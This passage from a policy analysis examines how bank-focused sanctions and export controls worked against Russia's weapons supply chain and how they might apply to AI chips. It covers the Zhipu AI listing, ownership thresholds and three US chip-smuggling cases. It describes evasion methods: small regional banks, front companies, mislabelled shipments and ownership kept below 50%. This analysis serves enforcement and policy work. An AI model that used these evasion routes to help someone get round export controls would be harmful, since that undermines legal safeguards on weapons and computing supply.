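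Knowledge includes being aware that a violation is highly probable. BIS can infer knowledge if a bank deliberately ignored the facts, so a bank cannot protect itself just by not asking its customers questions.

BIS accepts that banks lack the information to judge every payment before it goes through. It recommends that they look for red flags afterwards and refuse further business with the parties if they find one they cannot explain. The first shipment will therefore often get through, but blocking later ones still matters because Russia's weapons factories need new parts every month.

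For payments that probably relate to exports, BIS does recommend that banks check names in real time against lists of the parties it worries about most, such as foreign military intelligence bodies and some companies on the Entity List. BIS wants banks to treat any other customer on the Entity List as a serious risk, though they may still serve it.

Under the guidance, a suspicious activity report can also lead a bank to refuse later payments. After the bank files a report, BIS may send it further information that establishes a violation. The bank then knows of the violation, so General Prohibition 10 forbids it to finance that trade again, and it may have to close the customer's account. This would stop the next payment only if BIS read the report and replied in time.

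### What Russia could still buy

*Using the financial system to enforce export controls* (Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Brussels research institute Bruegel, tracks Russia's imports of high-priority goods through records of individual shipments. These imports fell from about $1.08 billion a month before the controls to $0.59 billion just after them, then recovered to $1.06 billion. They totalled $12.5 billion in 2023, 2% below the level before the invasion.

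The recovery came from new routes:

| Where the goods were last shipped from | Share of value, 2021 | Share of value, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that imposed the controls | 50.9% | 5.7% |
| Mainland China | 27.2% | 56.3% |
| Hong Kong | 14.4% | 19.3% |
| Turkey | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| UAE | 0.4% | 4.2% |

Companies from the countries that imposed the controls still accounted for 40% of the goods in 2023, mostly through factories and distributors in other countries. They also made 95% of the foreign parts that Ukraine had identified in Russian weapons. This may mean that Chinese parts were poor substitutes, or that Russia could still get the parts it already used.

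Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, published by the Kyiv School of Economics in April, find that Russia's imports of these goods fell by more than half for an extended period. But complete Russian shipment records are not available after 2023, so their later figures rely on the exports that other countries report. The UAE reports nothing at this level of detail, and traders have good reason to hide sales to Russia. When the researchers compared reported exports with the shipment records, they found that the reported exports were meaningfully too low. The shipment records are better evidence for 2023, and the size of any fall since then is uncertain.

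Russia's spending is also a poor guide to how much it received, because prices rose. *From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025) finds that Russia pays more for sanctioned goods even when they come from countries that have not imposed sanctions. Chinese exporters raised the price of controlled goods by 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, and by 9% for everyone else, according to Bank of Finland figures in The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025).

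Prices of military-related goods sold to Russia rose by an average of 75% across 14 countries, while prices of other goods sold to Russia did not change, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*. The price of Chinese ball bearings roughly doubled, as Russia spent 76% more on them in 2024 than in 2021 and received 13% fewer. If all high-priority goods had become 75% more expensive by 2023, Russia's almost unchanged spending would have bought about 44% less. This is a rough guess because the two sets of figures cover somewhat different goods and years.

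Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) give a higher figure in the July edition of the Kyiv tracker, *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*. They estimate that by 2025 Russia was paying China about 300% more than China's other customers did, or four times the price. Some of that gap existed before the war, perhaps because Russian firms buy better versions of a product or order fewer at a time. Russia's mark-up over world prices, across all its suppliers, was below 50% for most of the war. Risinger and Hilgenstock make no claim about what caused either mark-up and warn that the results depend heavily on the method. The Bank of Finland comparison is more useful here because it tracks how much prices changed.

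Most of the extra money Russian buyers pay seems to be profit. *Working Around Sanctions. What Cost to Russia?* (2025), from the French research institute CEPII, concludes that Russia's import prices rose mainly because exporters increased their margins, not because of the cost of rerouting goods. A seller who can charge a Russian buyer 87% more has a strong reason to keep looking for a bank that will take the payment.

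### Refused payments and the ways around them

Banks reacted to the executive order. In a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, Wally Adeyemo, then deputy Treasury secretary, said he could see a significant difference in financial flows, with banks potentially blocking transactions. Seven people told Reuters that the order's threat had slowed or disrupted payments between Turkey and Russia. Some of those payments were for Russian oil, which the order did not explicitly target, so banks were refusing more than the US had asked them to.

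Sumability's *Global banks distance themselves from Russia, fearing US sanctions* reports that the bank Emirates NBD closed Russian accounts and its Russia department, and that Turkish exports to Russia fell by a third. Both claims are consistent with the Reuters account, but the article is a brief summary of press coverage, which makes it weak evidence for the size of the effect. Large Chinese banks also delayed or rejected many Russian payments during 2024.

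Russian importers then looked for banks with less to lose from US sanctions, and some moved to small regional banks in China, near the Russian border, that did little business in dollars. A payment in renminbi, China's currency, can go directly from a Russian bank's account in China to the seller's account. No American bank handles the payment, so the US can't see it in its own banks' records or order them to stop it. The only remaining option is a secondary sanction against the Chinese bank, which deters the bank only if it needs dollars or has other business abroad.

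Other methods avoid bank payments for at least part of the transaction. Russian firms have bartered goods, such as wheat for Chinese cars. The U.S. Department of the Treasury described a network that sold Russian gold, converted the proceeds into ordinary money and cryptocurrency through front companies in Hong Kong and the UAE, then moved the money back into Russia's banks. These methods are slow and need intermediaries, who take a share. FinCEN's proposal on cross-border payments, which it withdrew in November 2026, would have extended identification rules to cryptocurrency, according to Law360.

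The early penalties fell on small banks. In January 2025 the US sanctioned Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan, accusing it of helping a sanctioned Russian bank evade the rules. In July 2025 the European Union banned transactions with two rural banks in north-eastern China. These penalties show other small banks that they can be caught too. Governments made a much larger threat against big banks but did not carry it out.

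### What the bank threat added

Timing helps separate the effect of the threat to banks from that of the controls on goods. Russia's imports halved in the spring of 2022, more than a year and a half before Executive Order 14114. The controls on goods probably caused much of that drop, though Western governments had also sanctioned Russian banks and many companies were choosing to leave Russia.

The reporting alerts did not prevent imports from recovering. Imports were about $530 million in June 2022, when FinCEN and BIS issued the first alert, and around $1 billion a month by the autumn. In December 2023, when Biden signed the order, they reached almost $1.4 billion. Russia might have imported more without the alerts, but reporting with no threat behind it clearly allowed a large trade to continue.

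India offers the best evidence that threatening banks can work. Risinger and colleagues looked at its exports to Russia in one tier of the list, which includes electronic components, navigation equipment and digital cameras. These exports were worth $1 million to $10 million in an average month in 2023 and reached $69 million in June 2024. In July, Adeyemo reportedly wrote to warn the association of Indian banks about financing sensitive goods for Russia. The exports rose to $137 million in August, second only to China's, but were down to $7 million by September.

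The controls on these goods had not changed much in those weeks, so they cannot easily explain a fall of 95%. However, trade peaked in August, after the letter, perhaps because buyers had already paid for that month's goods, and a surge that appeared within a few months might also have ended by itself. Risinger and colleagues themselves give some weight to efforts by Russia and India to balance their trade. Malaysia's exports in another tier also fell after August, from $20 million to less than $1 million a month for most of 2025, but the cause is not established.

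The surge in exports from India began after the executive order, so the general threat had not been enough to prevent it. Exports fell only after a senior official wrote to Indian banks, which had a lot of dollar business to protect.

The effect is much harder to find in China. China exported $1.9 billion of high-priority goods to Russia in the first half of 2025, about 7% less than a year earlier, according to the Polish research institute OSW. Other causes could account for a fall of that size. Risinger and Hilgenstock find no immediate rise in China's mark-up after the order. Chinese sellers should have charged more if payments had become much riskier. However, Russian buyers may have paid the extra cost as fees to payment agents, which would not appear in customs prices.

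### Should banks watch the goods?

The Bruegel paper recommends giving banks a formal duty to monitor trade in controlled goods and stop illicit payments. Russia's high-priority imports in 2023 involved more than a million transactions, too many for any agency to investigate. Banks already have compliance departments and have learned from large fines to take them seriously. Because Western companies are the first sellers of many of the goods, a Western bank is likely to be involved near the start of the chain of sales. Matthew Axelrod, then in charge of export enforcement at BIS, also said that every export has a related financial transaction.

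When a bank only transfers money, it sees the names of the two parties and perhaps a short note, so it usually has no record of what the buyer bought. It sees what is being sold when it provides trade finance, for example through a letter of credit, in which it promises to pay the seller once the shipping documents arrive.

*Decoding Sanctions*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, explains why banks struggle to spot payments for restricted goods. Governments define these goods by customs codes, which payment systems do not use. Banks mostly screen messages sent over SWIFT, the network that carries international payment instructions, and the remarks field in those messages is meant to help the money arrive rather than describe the goods. Most of the illicit trade also takes place outside trade finance. The payment may also take a different route from the goods. For example, it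 can pass through Germany while chips supposedly bound for Malaysia go from the US to Russia.

The Bruegel researchers propose requiring cross-border payments to include a description of the goods. They also want banks to look harder at who controls a customer. Under US and EU sanctions rules, a company counts as a blocked person's property when that person owns half of it or more. EU money-laundering law requires banks to identify anyone who ultimately controls the company, and treats a stake above 25% as a sign of control. The researchers do not want the new duty to lead banks to file more reports just to protect themselves.

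A smuggler would write "computer parts" or something similarly innocuous in the new field, so a compulsory description would do little to stop a payment when it is made. But customs officers could compare the description with the export declaration, and prosecutors could use a false one as evidence.

RUSI would rather have banks use the industry they already record for each customer. For each customs code, governments would publish the industry codes of firms that make or sell the product. A bank could then pick out its electronics wholesalers and examine those that are new, growing unusually fast or selling to unexpected places. This would cost little and could start soon. A front company could avoid the check by registering as a general trader, so RUSI suggests filtering general traders by owner and location as well.

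The two ideas would work better together, because one helps a bank choose which customers to question and the other gives it something to check their answers against. Neither is a general duty. Fazzi's *Export Controls, Sanctions, and Financial Intelligence* reports that the UK makes banks report suspected breaches of trade sanctions, while Switzerland does not. In both countries, reports about ordinary export-control violations still depend on money-laundering law.

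The Bruegel researchers would also give more of the work to manufacturers, who know exactly what they sell. Manufacturers would have to investigate their distributors and drop any that knowingly passed goods on to Russia. At present, a manufacturer whose sales to Turkey jump has little reason to ask why, as long as its direct customer is allowed to buy.

### What carries over to AI chips

AI chips are easier to track than most of the goods Russia buys. The average transaction in Russia's high-priority trade was worth less than $12,500, while the eight H100s in a single server cost $200,000 to $280,000. Orders on the scale of a frontier training run are also rare, so a bank could demand the invoice, the end user's name and the data centre's address for each one.

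The rules for AI chips are harder for a bank to apply than the rules for Russia. Nearly every chip sent to Russia needs a licence, so a bank can guess from the destination alone that a sale is restricted. China lawfully buys enormous numbers of chips and US rules restrict only some types, so the bank would need to know the chip's model and performance as well as the buyer. If a front company in Singapore orders servers for delivery there, neither the shipment nor the payment appears to involve China.

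Russia's experience also gives a rough idea of what evasion might cost a well-funded buyer. An 87% mark-up would add $0.7–1 billion to the $0.8–1.1 billion price of the 32,500 chips in the earlier example. That would deter many companies, but probably not one of China's largest internet groups or a government.

Threats to cut banks off from the dollar would be most credible where front companies operate, such as Singapore, Malaysia or the UAE, because banks there need dollars and earn little from Chinese AI developers. They would be much less credible against China's largest banks, which are among the biggest in the world. Cutting one of them off would disrupt payments for ordinary trade between China and the US, including those of American companies. Hilgenstock and colleagues note that China wants to avoid secondary sanctions, especially on its financial sector, so the threat has some force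 even if nobody carries it out. But Chinese banks gave up relatively little when they turned away Russian customers, and their government would object far more strongly if they turned away Chinese AI companies.

General Prohibition 10 applies only to items that someone has exported, or is about to export, in violation of the rules. When a Chinese developer rents chips in a lawfully supplied data centre abroad, a bank that pays the bill is not financing such an item, unless the government makes the rental itself a violation. The rule also does not cover chips that an American developer buys at home. To use banks against domestic training runs, Congress would first have to limit training by law and then forbid banks to finance anyone who broke that limit.

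FinCEN does not appear to have issued an alert devoted to AI chips, and there is no known case of the US sanctioning a bank for handling payments for them. The worldwide notice of November 2023 comes closest to such an alert. It lists AI chips and graphics processors among the technologies that deserve scrutiny, along with quantum technology, hypersonic technology and several others. Executive Order 14114 concerns only Russia. *FinCEN warns financial institutions of the risk of supporting IRGC procurement networks* (2026), by the law firm Willkie, describes an alert that FinCEN issued in May 2026 about procurement networks, but those networks served Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

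BIS's October 2024 guidance has more practical bearing on Chinese AI. BIS wants banks to check certain names in real time, including companies with a "footnote 4" on the Entity List, a label it has given to Chinese supercomputer and AI chip firms. A bank only has to match one of these names to hold a payment and ask for the licence, without identifying a chip or understanding a shipping route. This works only if BIS has listed the company and the company pays under its listed name.

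## Blacklisting an AI developer: Zhipu AI and the tests of ownership

In January 2025 BIS put Zhipu AI on the Entity List because of its AI research. Zhipu is a Beijing company that grew out of work at Tsinghua University and makes the GLM family of language models. Like every other company in China, it already needed a licence to buy the most advanced American chips, so its case is a test of what a government gains by also listing one developer individually.

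### Why BIS listed Zhipu

The notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives its reasons in a single sentence, which states that Zhipu and nine related companies advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". BIS did not accuse them of smuggling chips, and it named no model or military customer.

BIS can act on so little because the legal standard is low. A committee drawn from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, needs only reasonable cause to believe that a company threatens US security or foreign policy interests. It can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Zhipu's listing took effect on the day of publication, though goods already on their way had until February 18 to arrive. Anyone sending Zhipu an item covered by US export rules now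 needs a licence, which BIS refuses by default.

A few months later, in May 2025, BIS came close to penalising training itself. It issued guidance warning foreign companies that it might add them to the Entity List for training certain models on behalf of parties headquartered in China. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, the warning covers models that could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and applies even if nobody has broken an export rule. But the statute behind the Entity List authorises a list of "foreign persons", so BIS could not use it to enforce a training limit on an American developer.

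### What Zhipu did next

Zhipu called the decision baseless. In a statement reproduced by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, it said that the listing "will not materially affect our business". Zhipu was still raising money, so it had good reason to say this, but what happened to the company over the next year was consistent with the claim.

In March 2025 Zhipu announced more than 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) in new funding from investors including state-backed funds in Hangzhou. It released GLM-4.5 in July 2025 and GLM-5 in February 2026, and let anyone download both. On January 8, 2026 it listed its shares in Hong Kong under the name Knowledge Atlas, one of its aliases in the US notice, and raised about $560 million.

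These models needed much less computing than the largest American ones. GLM-5 uses about 40 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, for each token (a word or piece of a word), and Zhipu trained it on about 28.5 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, the final run took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 7% of the 10^26 FLOP example and less than 1% of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. About 2,200 H100s could do this run in 90 days, for around $13 million in rent at the October 2026 transaction price. A blacklist must have very few gaps to keep a company from getting that many chips.

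Zhipu has said little about which chips it uses for its main language models. In January 2026, it announced that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. This shows that Zhipu can train a model without American chips, but GLM-Image is far smaller than GLM-5. Chinese companies also still had Nvidia chips they had bought lawfully before the US tightened its rules in October 2023.

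### What the listing stopped

The listing did not stop Zhipu from training models or raising money. It probably made little difference to Zhipu's supply of the best chips either, because Zhipu already needed a licence to buy them before January 2025.

The blacklisting made more difference to goods that other Chinese companies may buy. Nvidia has designed slower chips for China, and in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let China buy the H200, a more powerful version of the H100. An unlisted Chinese company has some chance of getting a licence to buy H200s, while Zhipu has to overcome the presumption of refusal. Such licences also limit remote use, which may keep Zhipu from renting H200s from another Chinese company.

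Even this effect is hard to measure. Zhipu's models might have been better if BIS had never listed it, but its Chinese competitors were short of chips too. DeepSeek, which was not on the list in 2025, also trained strong models under the general chip ban and turned to Huawei. If Zhipu had fallen far behind DeepSeek after January 2025, that would have been some evidence that the listing hurt, but it did not obviously fall behind. A comparison of only two companies also cannot separate a small effect from differences in talent or funding.

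### What an SDN listing would have done

The Treasury could have put Zhipu on OFAC's SDN list instead. The result would be much the same for an order of H100s, since the seller would need a licence to fill it under either list.

The lists differ more when Zhipu rents chips. BIS did not regard cloud computing as an export, so an American cloud company could rent chips to Zhipu without breaking the Entity List rules. Since November 2026, BIS has required licences for chips in data centres that rent a large amount of computing to companies with Chinese headquarters. An SDN listing would require an American cloud company to end the contract at once, however few chips Zhipu was using. It would not directly require a Malaysian cloud company to do the same, but any payment in dollars would normally pass through an American bank, which would have to freeze it. The Malaysian company might also fear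 being sanctioned itself.

An American bank can keep an account open for Zhipu while the company is on the Entity List, but if Zhipu were added to the SDN list, the bank would have to freeze the money and report it to OFAC.

An Entity List entry does not bar anyone from buying a company's shares. A separate Treasury rule, in force since January 2025, restricts some American investment in Chinese AI developers but makes exceptions for publicly traded shares. After an SDN listing, American investors would need permission to buy Zhipu's shares or sell the ones they held. Banks in Hong Kong that need dollars would probably have refused to manage Zhipu's share sale, so the difference between the two listings would have mattered most to Zhipu when it sold shares.

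### Whether to use the SDN list

No leading AI developer appears to be on the SDN list. In April 2026, *Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology Co., Ltd*, a page from Base, a service that searches government lists, showed no match for Zhipu. Sberbank, which also develops language models, is on the list, but the US listed it for its role in Russia's finances.

The case for using the SDN list is that a bank or cloud company only has to match a name. The list also covers services, which matters when a developer can rent all the computing it needs.

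One objection is that a Chinese developer can do without dollars. It can raise yuan from state funds, pay a Chinese cloud company in yuan and train on chips already in China. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, released its GigaChat models in 2023, the year after the US froze its assets, although it has far more money than most AI companies. A freeze also wouldn't stop people from using models they have already downloaded, and American companies that pay Zhipu for services would risk penalties.

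China would also be likely to retaliate. The US suspended a much narrower change to the Entity List as part of a trade truce with China in November 2025, so it would presumably hesitate to freeze the assets of a well-known Chinese company. This is probably the main reason no major Chinese AI developer is on the SDN list, though the threat of sanctions will eventually become less credible if the US never carries it out.

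For now, BIS remains the more active agency. Schwartz, a reporter at The Information, writes that BIS has formally investigated whether Chinese developers such as Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had access to advanced US chips.

### How a list reaches subsidiaries

A company on a list can buy through a subsidiary that is not on it. BIS tried to prevent this in Zhipu's case by naming ten companies and giving their addresses, four of which are in the same building in Beijing. An exporter can compare an order with those names and addresses, but a subsidiary that Zhipu later registers in another city will match neither.

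OFAC avoids this problem with its 50% rule. If listed parties together own half or more of a company, directly or through other companies, that company counts as listed too, even if OFAC has never named it.

In September 2025, BIS adopted a similar rule, often called the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed parties. About six weeks later, on November 10, BIS suspended the rule for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the US-China trade truce, so whether exporters must check for listed owners now depends largely on trade talks.

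Advanced chips come under a different test, which does not depend on any list. Since November 17, 2023, an exporter has needed a licence to send such chips to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, meaning one under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule applies wherever the buyer is located outside the United States, so an exporter needs a licence to supply a Shenzhen company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur just as it would in Shenzhen. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirms that the requirement also covers servers containing the chips.

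For about a year, many exporters were unsure whether this headquarters test still applied. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved most of it into the AI Diffusion Rule, a new worldwide licensing system for chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, states that the headquarters test had applied all along.

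According to The Blaze, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official who helped design the Biden-era controls, wrote that Chinese companies had been buying the chips in the meantime, "very likely at scale". He gave no figure, and nobody seems to have published one. Data centre operators acting in good faith do not have to stop using chips they already have, so whatever Chinese subsidiaries bought in that year may stay in service. Any subsidiary that bought a few thousand chips would have enough for a training run the size of GLM-5's.

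The seller has to find out who the ultimate parent is. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises exporters to trace a customer's beneficial owners, much as banks do. But Hogan Lovells, another law firm, warns that BIS could enforce the test under strict liability, so it could penalise a seller even for an honest mistake. A chip exporter therefore has more reason than a bank to check what customers say about their owners.

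### One company under three tests

Suppose an AI developer in Beijing owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a data centre company in Malaysia. Local investors own the rest. The Malaysian company orders 4,060 servers, enough for the example training run.

If the developer is on the SDN list, OFAC also treats the Singapore company as blocked, because the developer owns more than half of it. OFAC treats the Malaysian company as blocked too, because the Singapore company owns more than half of it. The developer's economic share of the Malaysian company is only 36% (60% of 60%), but OFAC tests ownership one company at a time and doesn't multiply the shares.

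If the developer is on the Entity List instead, BIS's 50% rule would restrict sales of nearly all American goods to the Malaysian company in the same way. While the rule is suspended, the seller needs a licence under the Entity List only if BIS has named the Malaysian company itself. But the order is for advanced chips and the ultimate parent is in Beijing, so the seller still needs a licence under the headquarters test.

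Small changes to the chain produce different answers:

| Change | OFAC's 50% rule (developer on the SDN list) | BIS's 50% rule, if in force (developer on the Entity List) | Headquarters test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Blocked | Licence for nearly all US goods | Licence for advanced chips |
| The Singapore company owns only 49% of the Malaysian one | Not blocked | No licence | Depends on who counts as the ultimate parent |
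| The developer is on neither list | Not blocked | No licence | Licence for advanced chips |
| The developer moves its headquarters to Singapore | Blocked | Licence for nearly all US goods | No licence |
| The buyer is in California and takes delivery there | Blocked | No licence, as nothing is exported | No licence, as nothing is exported |

A developer can bring its ownership below 50% by selling 11% of the Malaysian company to a friend, and the paperwork might cost a few thousand dollars. The headquarters test is harder to escape because BIS's guidance sets no percentage, and moving a headquarters is a much bigger step than selling shares. The lack of a percentage also leaves honest sellers unsure about joint ventures. The cheapest way around both BIS tests may be to buy the chips in the United States.

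### Chinese-owned buyers in California

CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026), published on November 25, identified two California buyers with Chinese owners. According to Deutscher's *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (2026), C4ADS, a research group that tracks sanctions evasion, did the analysis for CBS.

RiCloud AI, in San Jose, belongs to Yuxing InfoTech, a Shenzhen-based company listed in Hong Kong. Nvidia made RiCloud a partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after RiCloud was incorporated. The partnership gave it priority access to chips and technical support. Faisal (2026), in *CBS Investigation*, adds that Yuxing's chief executive has a degree from a university run by the Chinese military.

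In 2026 RiCloud agreed to a $120 million lease of 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to a Taiwanese company known for importing whisky. The company's profit the year before was $609,000, so it would need nearly 200 years of such profits to pay. A mismatch between an order and the customer's business is a standard red flag, though many companies have recently moved into AI from other businesses. Anyone who looked up this customer would have noticed the mismatch.

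Aivres makes servers and has Nvidia's highest partner rank. It shared the name Inspur with its Chinese parent until BIS put the parent on the Entity List in March 2023, and then changed its name. Aivres itself is not on the list. It exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, according to a New York Times investigation described by Asia Times. More than $3 billion of that was computers with Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced at the time. The 32,500 H100s in the example would cost about a third as much as those computers.

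Nvidia's sales to both companies were lawful on the facts CBS reported. The headquarters test applies only to destinations outside the United States, and a delivery in California is not an export. Nvidia would have broken the rules only if it had known a buyer was about to export the chips illegally. AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026) notes that the US government has accused neither buyer of wrongdoing.

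Some of what the buyers did next is less clearly lawful. RiCloud's lease raises no export problem if the servers stayed in the United States. If RiCloud sent its own servers to a data centre abroad, it needed a licence, because its ultimate parent is in Shenzhen.

Whether Aivres needed a licence depends on who received the servers. Kommersant's *CBS* (2026) names the recipients as Megaspeed and Aolani, cloud companies operating in Malaysia that served Chinese customers such as Alibaba. At the time, Aivres needed a licence to send Blackwell chips to a Malaysian company whose ultimate parent was Chinese, but not to one that was independent of China. OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls* (2026), an automatically written entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the exports led to federal investigations.

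Renting the chips to Chinese customers was widely considered lawful. Tom's Hardware describes an earlier case in which Aivres bought Nvidia chips and a company in Jakarta later rented 2,300 of them to INF Tech, a startup in Shanghai. Lawyers called the arrangement completely legal. When BIS restricted such rentals in November 2026, it also made claims about the legality of past rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls those claims contestable, and a court may have to decide whether they are correct.

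BIS's 50% rule would not have stopped Nvidia from selling to Aivres in California even if it had been in force. OFAC's rule would have, if Inspur had been on the SDN list and owned at least half of Aivres. A simpler remedy would be to extend the headquarters test to sales inside the United States, though Congress might have to act because BIS's present powers concern exports. Some Chinese-owned companies need AI chips for ordinary business in the US, so a duty to report large purchases might be more proportionate than a ban.

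CBS found these owners in corporate filings and other public records, which Nvidia could also have read. A buyer who lies is harder to identify. C4ADS also examined Topmost, a company reportedly linked to a California businessman whom prosecutors recently charged with smuggling Nvidia chips to China. Topmost's website described it as an authorised reseller for the server maker 2CRSi. In October 2026, 2CRSi disclosed that it had received a grand jury subpoena about a client it had reported to the authorities.

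## Front companies that bought Nvidia chips

Anyone who looked up RiCloud or Aivres could find a Chinese parent company, so a smuggler would rather buy through a company without one. Since November 2025, US prosecutors have made public three cases about small companies in Florida, Texas and California that bought Nvidia chips for customers in China. The owner of the Texas company has pleaded guilty, while the charges in the other two cases are unproven. All three companies received large sums from abroad, so the cases give some idea of what a bank could have noticed.

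### Janford Realtor

The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens And Chinese Nationals Arrested For Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) announced charges against four men. Two of them, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, allegedly owned Janford Realtor, of Tampa, Florida, and used it as a front. Prosecutors say Janford never took part in a property deal. Fortune (2025) reports that, according to the indictment, Ho, Li and a third man, Jing Chen, looked for customers in China and placed orders through Janford and a second American company. The fourth man, Brian Raymond, allegedly supplied chips through his electronics company in Alabama.

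More than $3.89 million came from China by bank wire. The indictment lists nine wires, and the money-laundering charges concern transfers from two Chinese companies to Janford and to Raymond's company, according to *Tech company CTO and others indicted for exporting Nvidia chips to China*. The men also allegedly paid each other commissions on the sales.

Prosecutors say the group exported 400 A100s, the model before the H100, through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so these chips could match roughly 126 H100s. They would take more than four years to complete a training run the size of GLM-5's. The group then allegedly tried to export 50 H200s and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s, but agents stopped both shipments.

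None of the men applied for a licence, and prosecutors say they lied about where the chips were going. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) quotes a senior Justice Department official who accused them of falsifying paperwork and creating fake contracts. If the charges are true, Raymond knew the chips were for illegal export.

The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement how the investigation began. The case seems to have moved slowly. In *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, published on November 30, Faisal (2026) counted eleven people charged and two guilty pleas across four chip-smuggling cases. If the two pleas are those of Hao Global and its owner, no Janford defendant had pleaded guilty by then.

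### Hao Global

Alan Hao Hsu, of Missouri City, Texas, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export on October 10, 2025. According to the US Department of Justice, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. KEDT (2025), a public broadcaster in South Texas, reported that the local US attorney described this as the first conviction in a case about diverting AI chips.

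Much of the $160 million worth of chips never got to China. Covering Katy, a local news site, reports from court documents that Hsu bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth from a supplier in North Carolina, and paid $53 million. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China. Particle News reports that court filings mention more than 7,000 chips, so the average price was about $23,000 at most. At that price, $50 million would buy about 2,200 chips, roughly the number needed for a 90-day training run the size of GLM-5's.

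Hao Global had almost no assets. The US attorney said that Hsu funded the scheme with more than $50 million in wire transfers from companies and individuals with ties to China, including some from a logistics company in Hong Kong. Hao Global sent the restricted AI chips through Singapore and Malaysia with false shipping papers. Dennis reports that the labels described them as "adapter modules" and "computer servers".

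Investigators seem to have made a lot of progress by tracking the chips. Hsu's case is part of Operation Gatekeeper, in which agents also arrested two other businessmen, according to Click2Houston (2025). Particle News mentions a seizure in Atlanta in February 2025 and an undercover agent who saw people relabelling chips in a New Jersey warehouse, though these events may concern the other two men. CyberScoop reports that BIS investigators swore affidavits describing the chips.

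The authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash, according to Dallas Express. The seizures and the $50 million in chips that reached China add up to nearly twice what Hsu paid his supplier, so the seizures probably included property from other people in the operation. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing set for February 18, 2026. Faisal's November summary does not mention a sentence.

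### Earthmade Computer

In the newest and largest of the three cases, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in City of Industry, near Los Angeles, on October 1, 2026. The US Department of Justice accuses him of smuggling servers with American-made AI chips to China in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). No court has yet tested the charges.

MyNewsLA's *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026) summarises the indictment. In 2023 and 2024, Lui and others allegedly bought servers from US manufacturers and gave them false documents naming end users and destinations that did not require a licence. The servers went first to countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and then to China.

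Two companies in Malaysia paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. Prokerala's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026) calls them shipping companies, while MyNewsLA says only that they were involved in the shipments. Dennis says the money was wired, but the fuller reports on the indictment say only that Earthmade received it. The scheme allegedly began in 2023, so earlier payments may account for the rest of the $300 million.

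One order shows how the scheme allegedly worked. In January 2024, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and arranged to ship them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The packing list disclosed that the servers contained restricted chips, but the alleged lie was about who would use them. In March, one of Lui's partners told a Malaysian government official by email that the 27 servers had gone on to a buyer in China.

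The email is odd because it told a government official what the other documents concealed. Perhaps the official had asked, and the partner thought sending the servers to China broke only American law. US investigators have not explained how they found the scheme, but they may have learned of it from such a message. An FBI official has claimed that Lui sold the technology to the Chinese government, which goes further than the reported indictment.

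At about $281,000 per server, $300 million would buy around 1,070 servers. If each held eight chips, that would be about 8,500 chips, about a quarter of the 32,500 in the example training run.

| | Janford Realtor | Hao Global | Earthmade Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the claims | Alleged, indictment of November 2025 | Admitted, guilty plea of October 2025 | Alleged, indictment of September 2026 |
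| Goods | 400 A100s exported, two later shipments stopped | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s exported or attempted | More than $300 million of servers |
| Money received | More than $3.89 million | More than $50 million | More than $176 million |
| Who paid | Two companies in China | Companies and individuals tied to China | Two companies in Malaysia |
| Main deception | Destination | Contents of the boxes | End users and destination |

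### What a bank could have noticed

Hao Global should have been the easiest of the three for a bank to spot. It had almost no assets, but it received more than $50 million from abroad in about eight months and paid nearly all of it to one supplier. A bank that looked at the payers would also have found a logistics company, which would normally have little reason to buy tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips.

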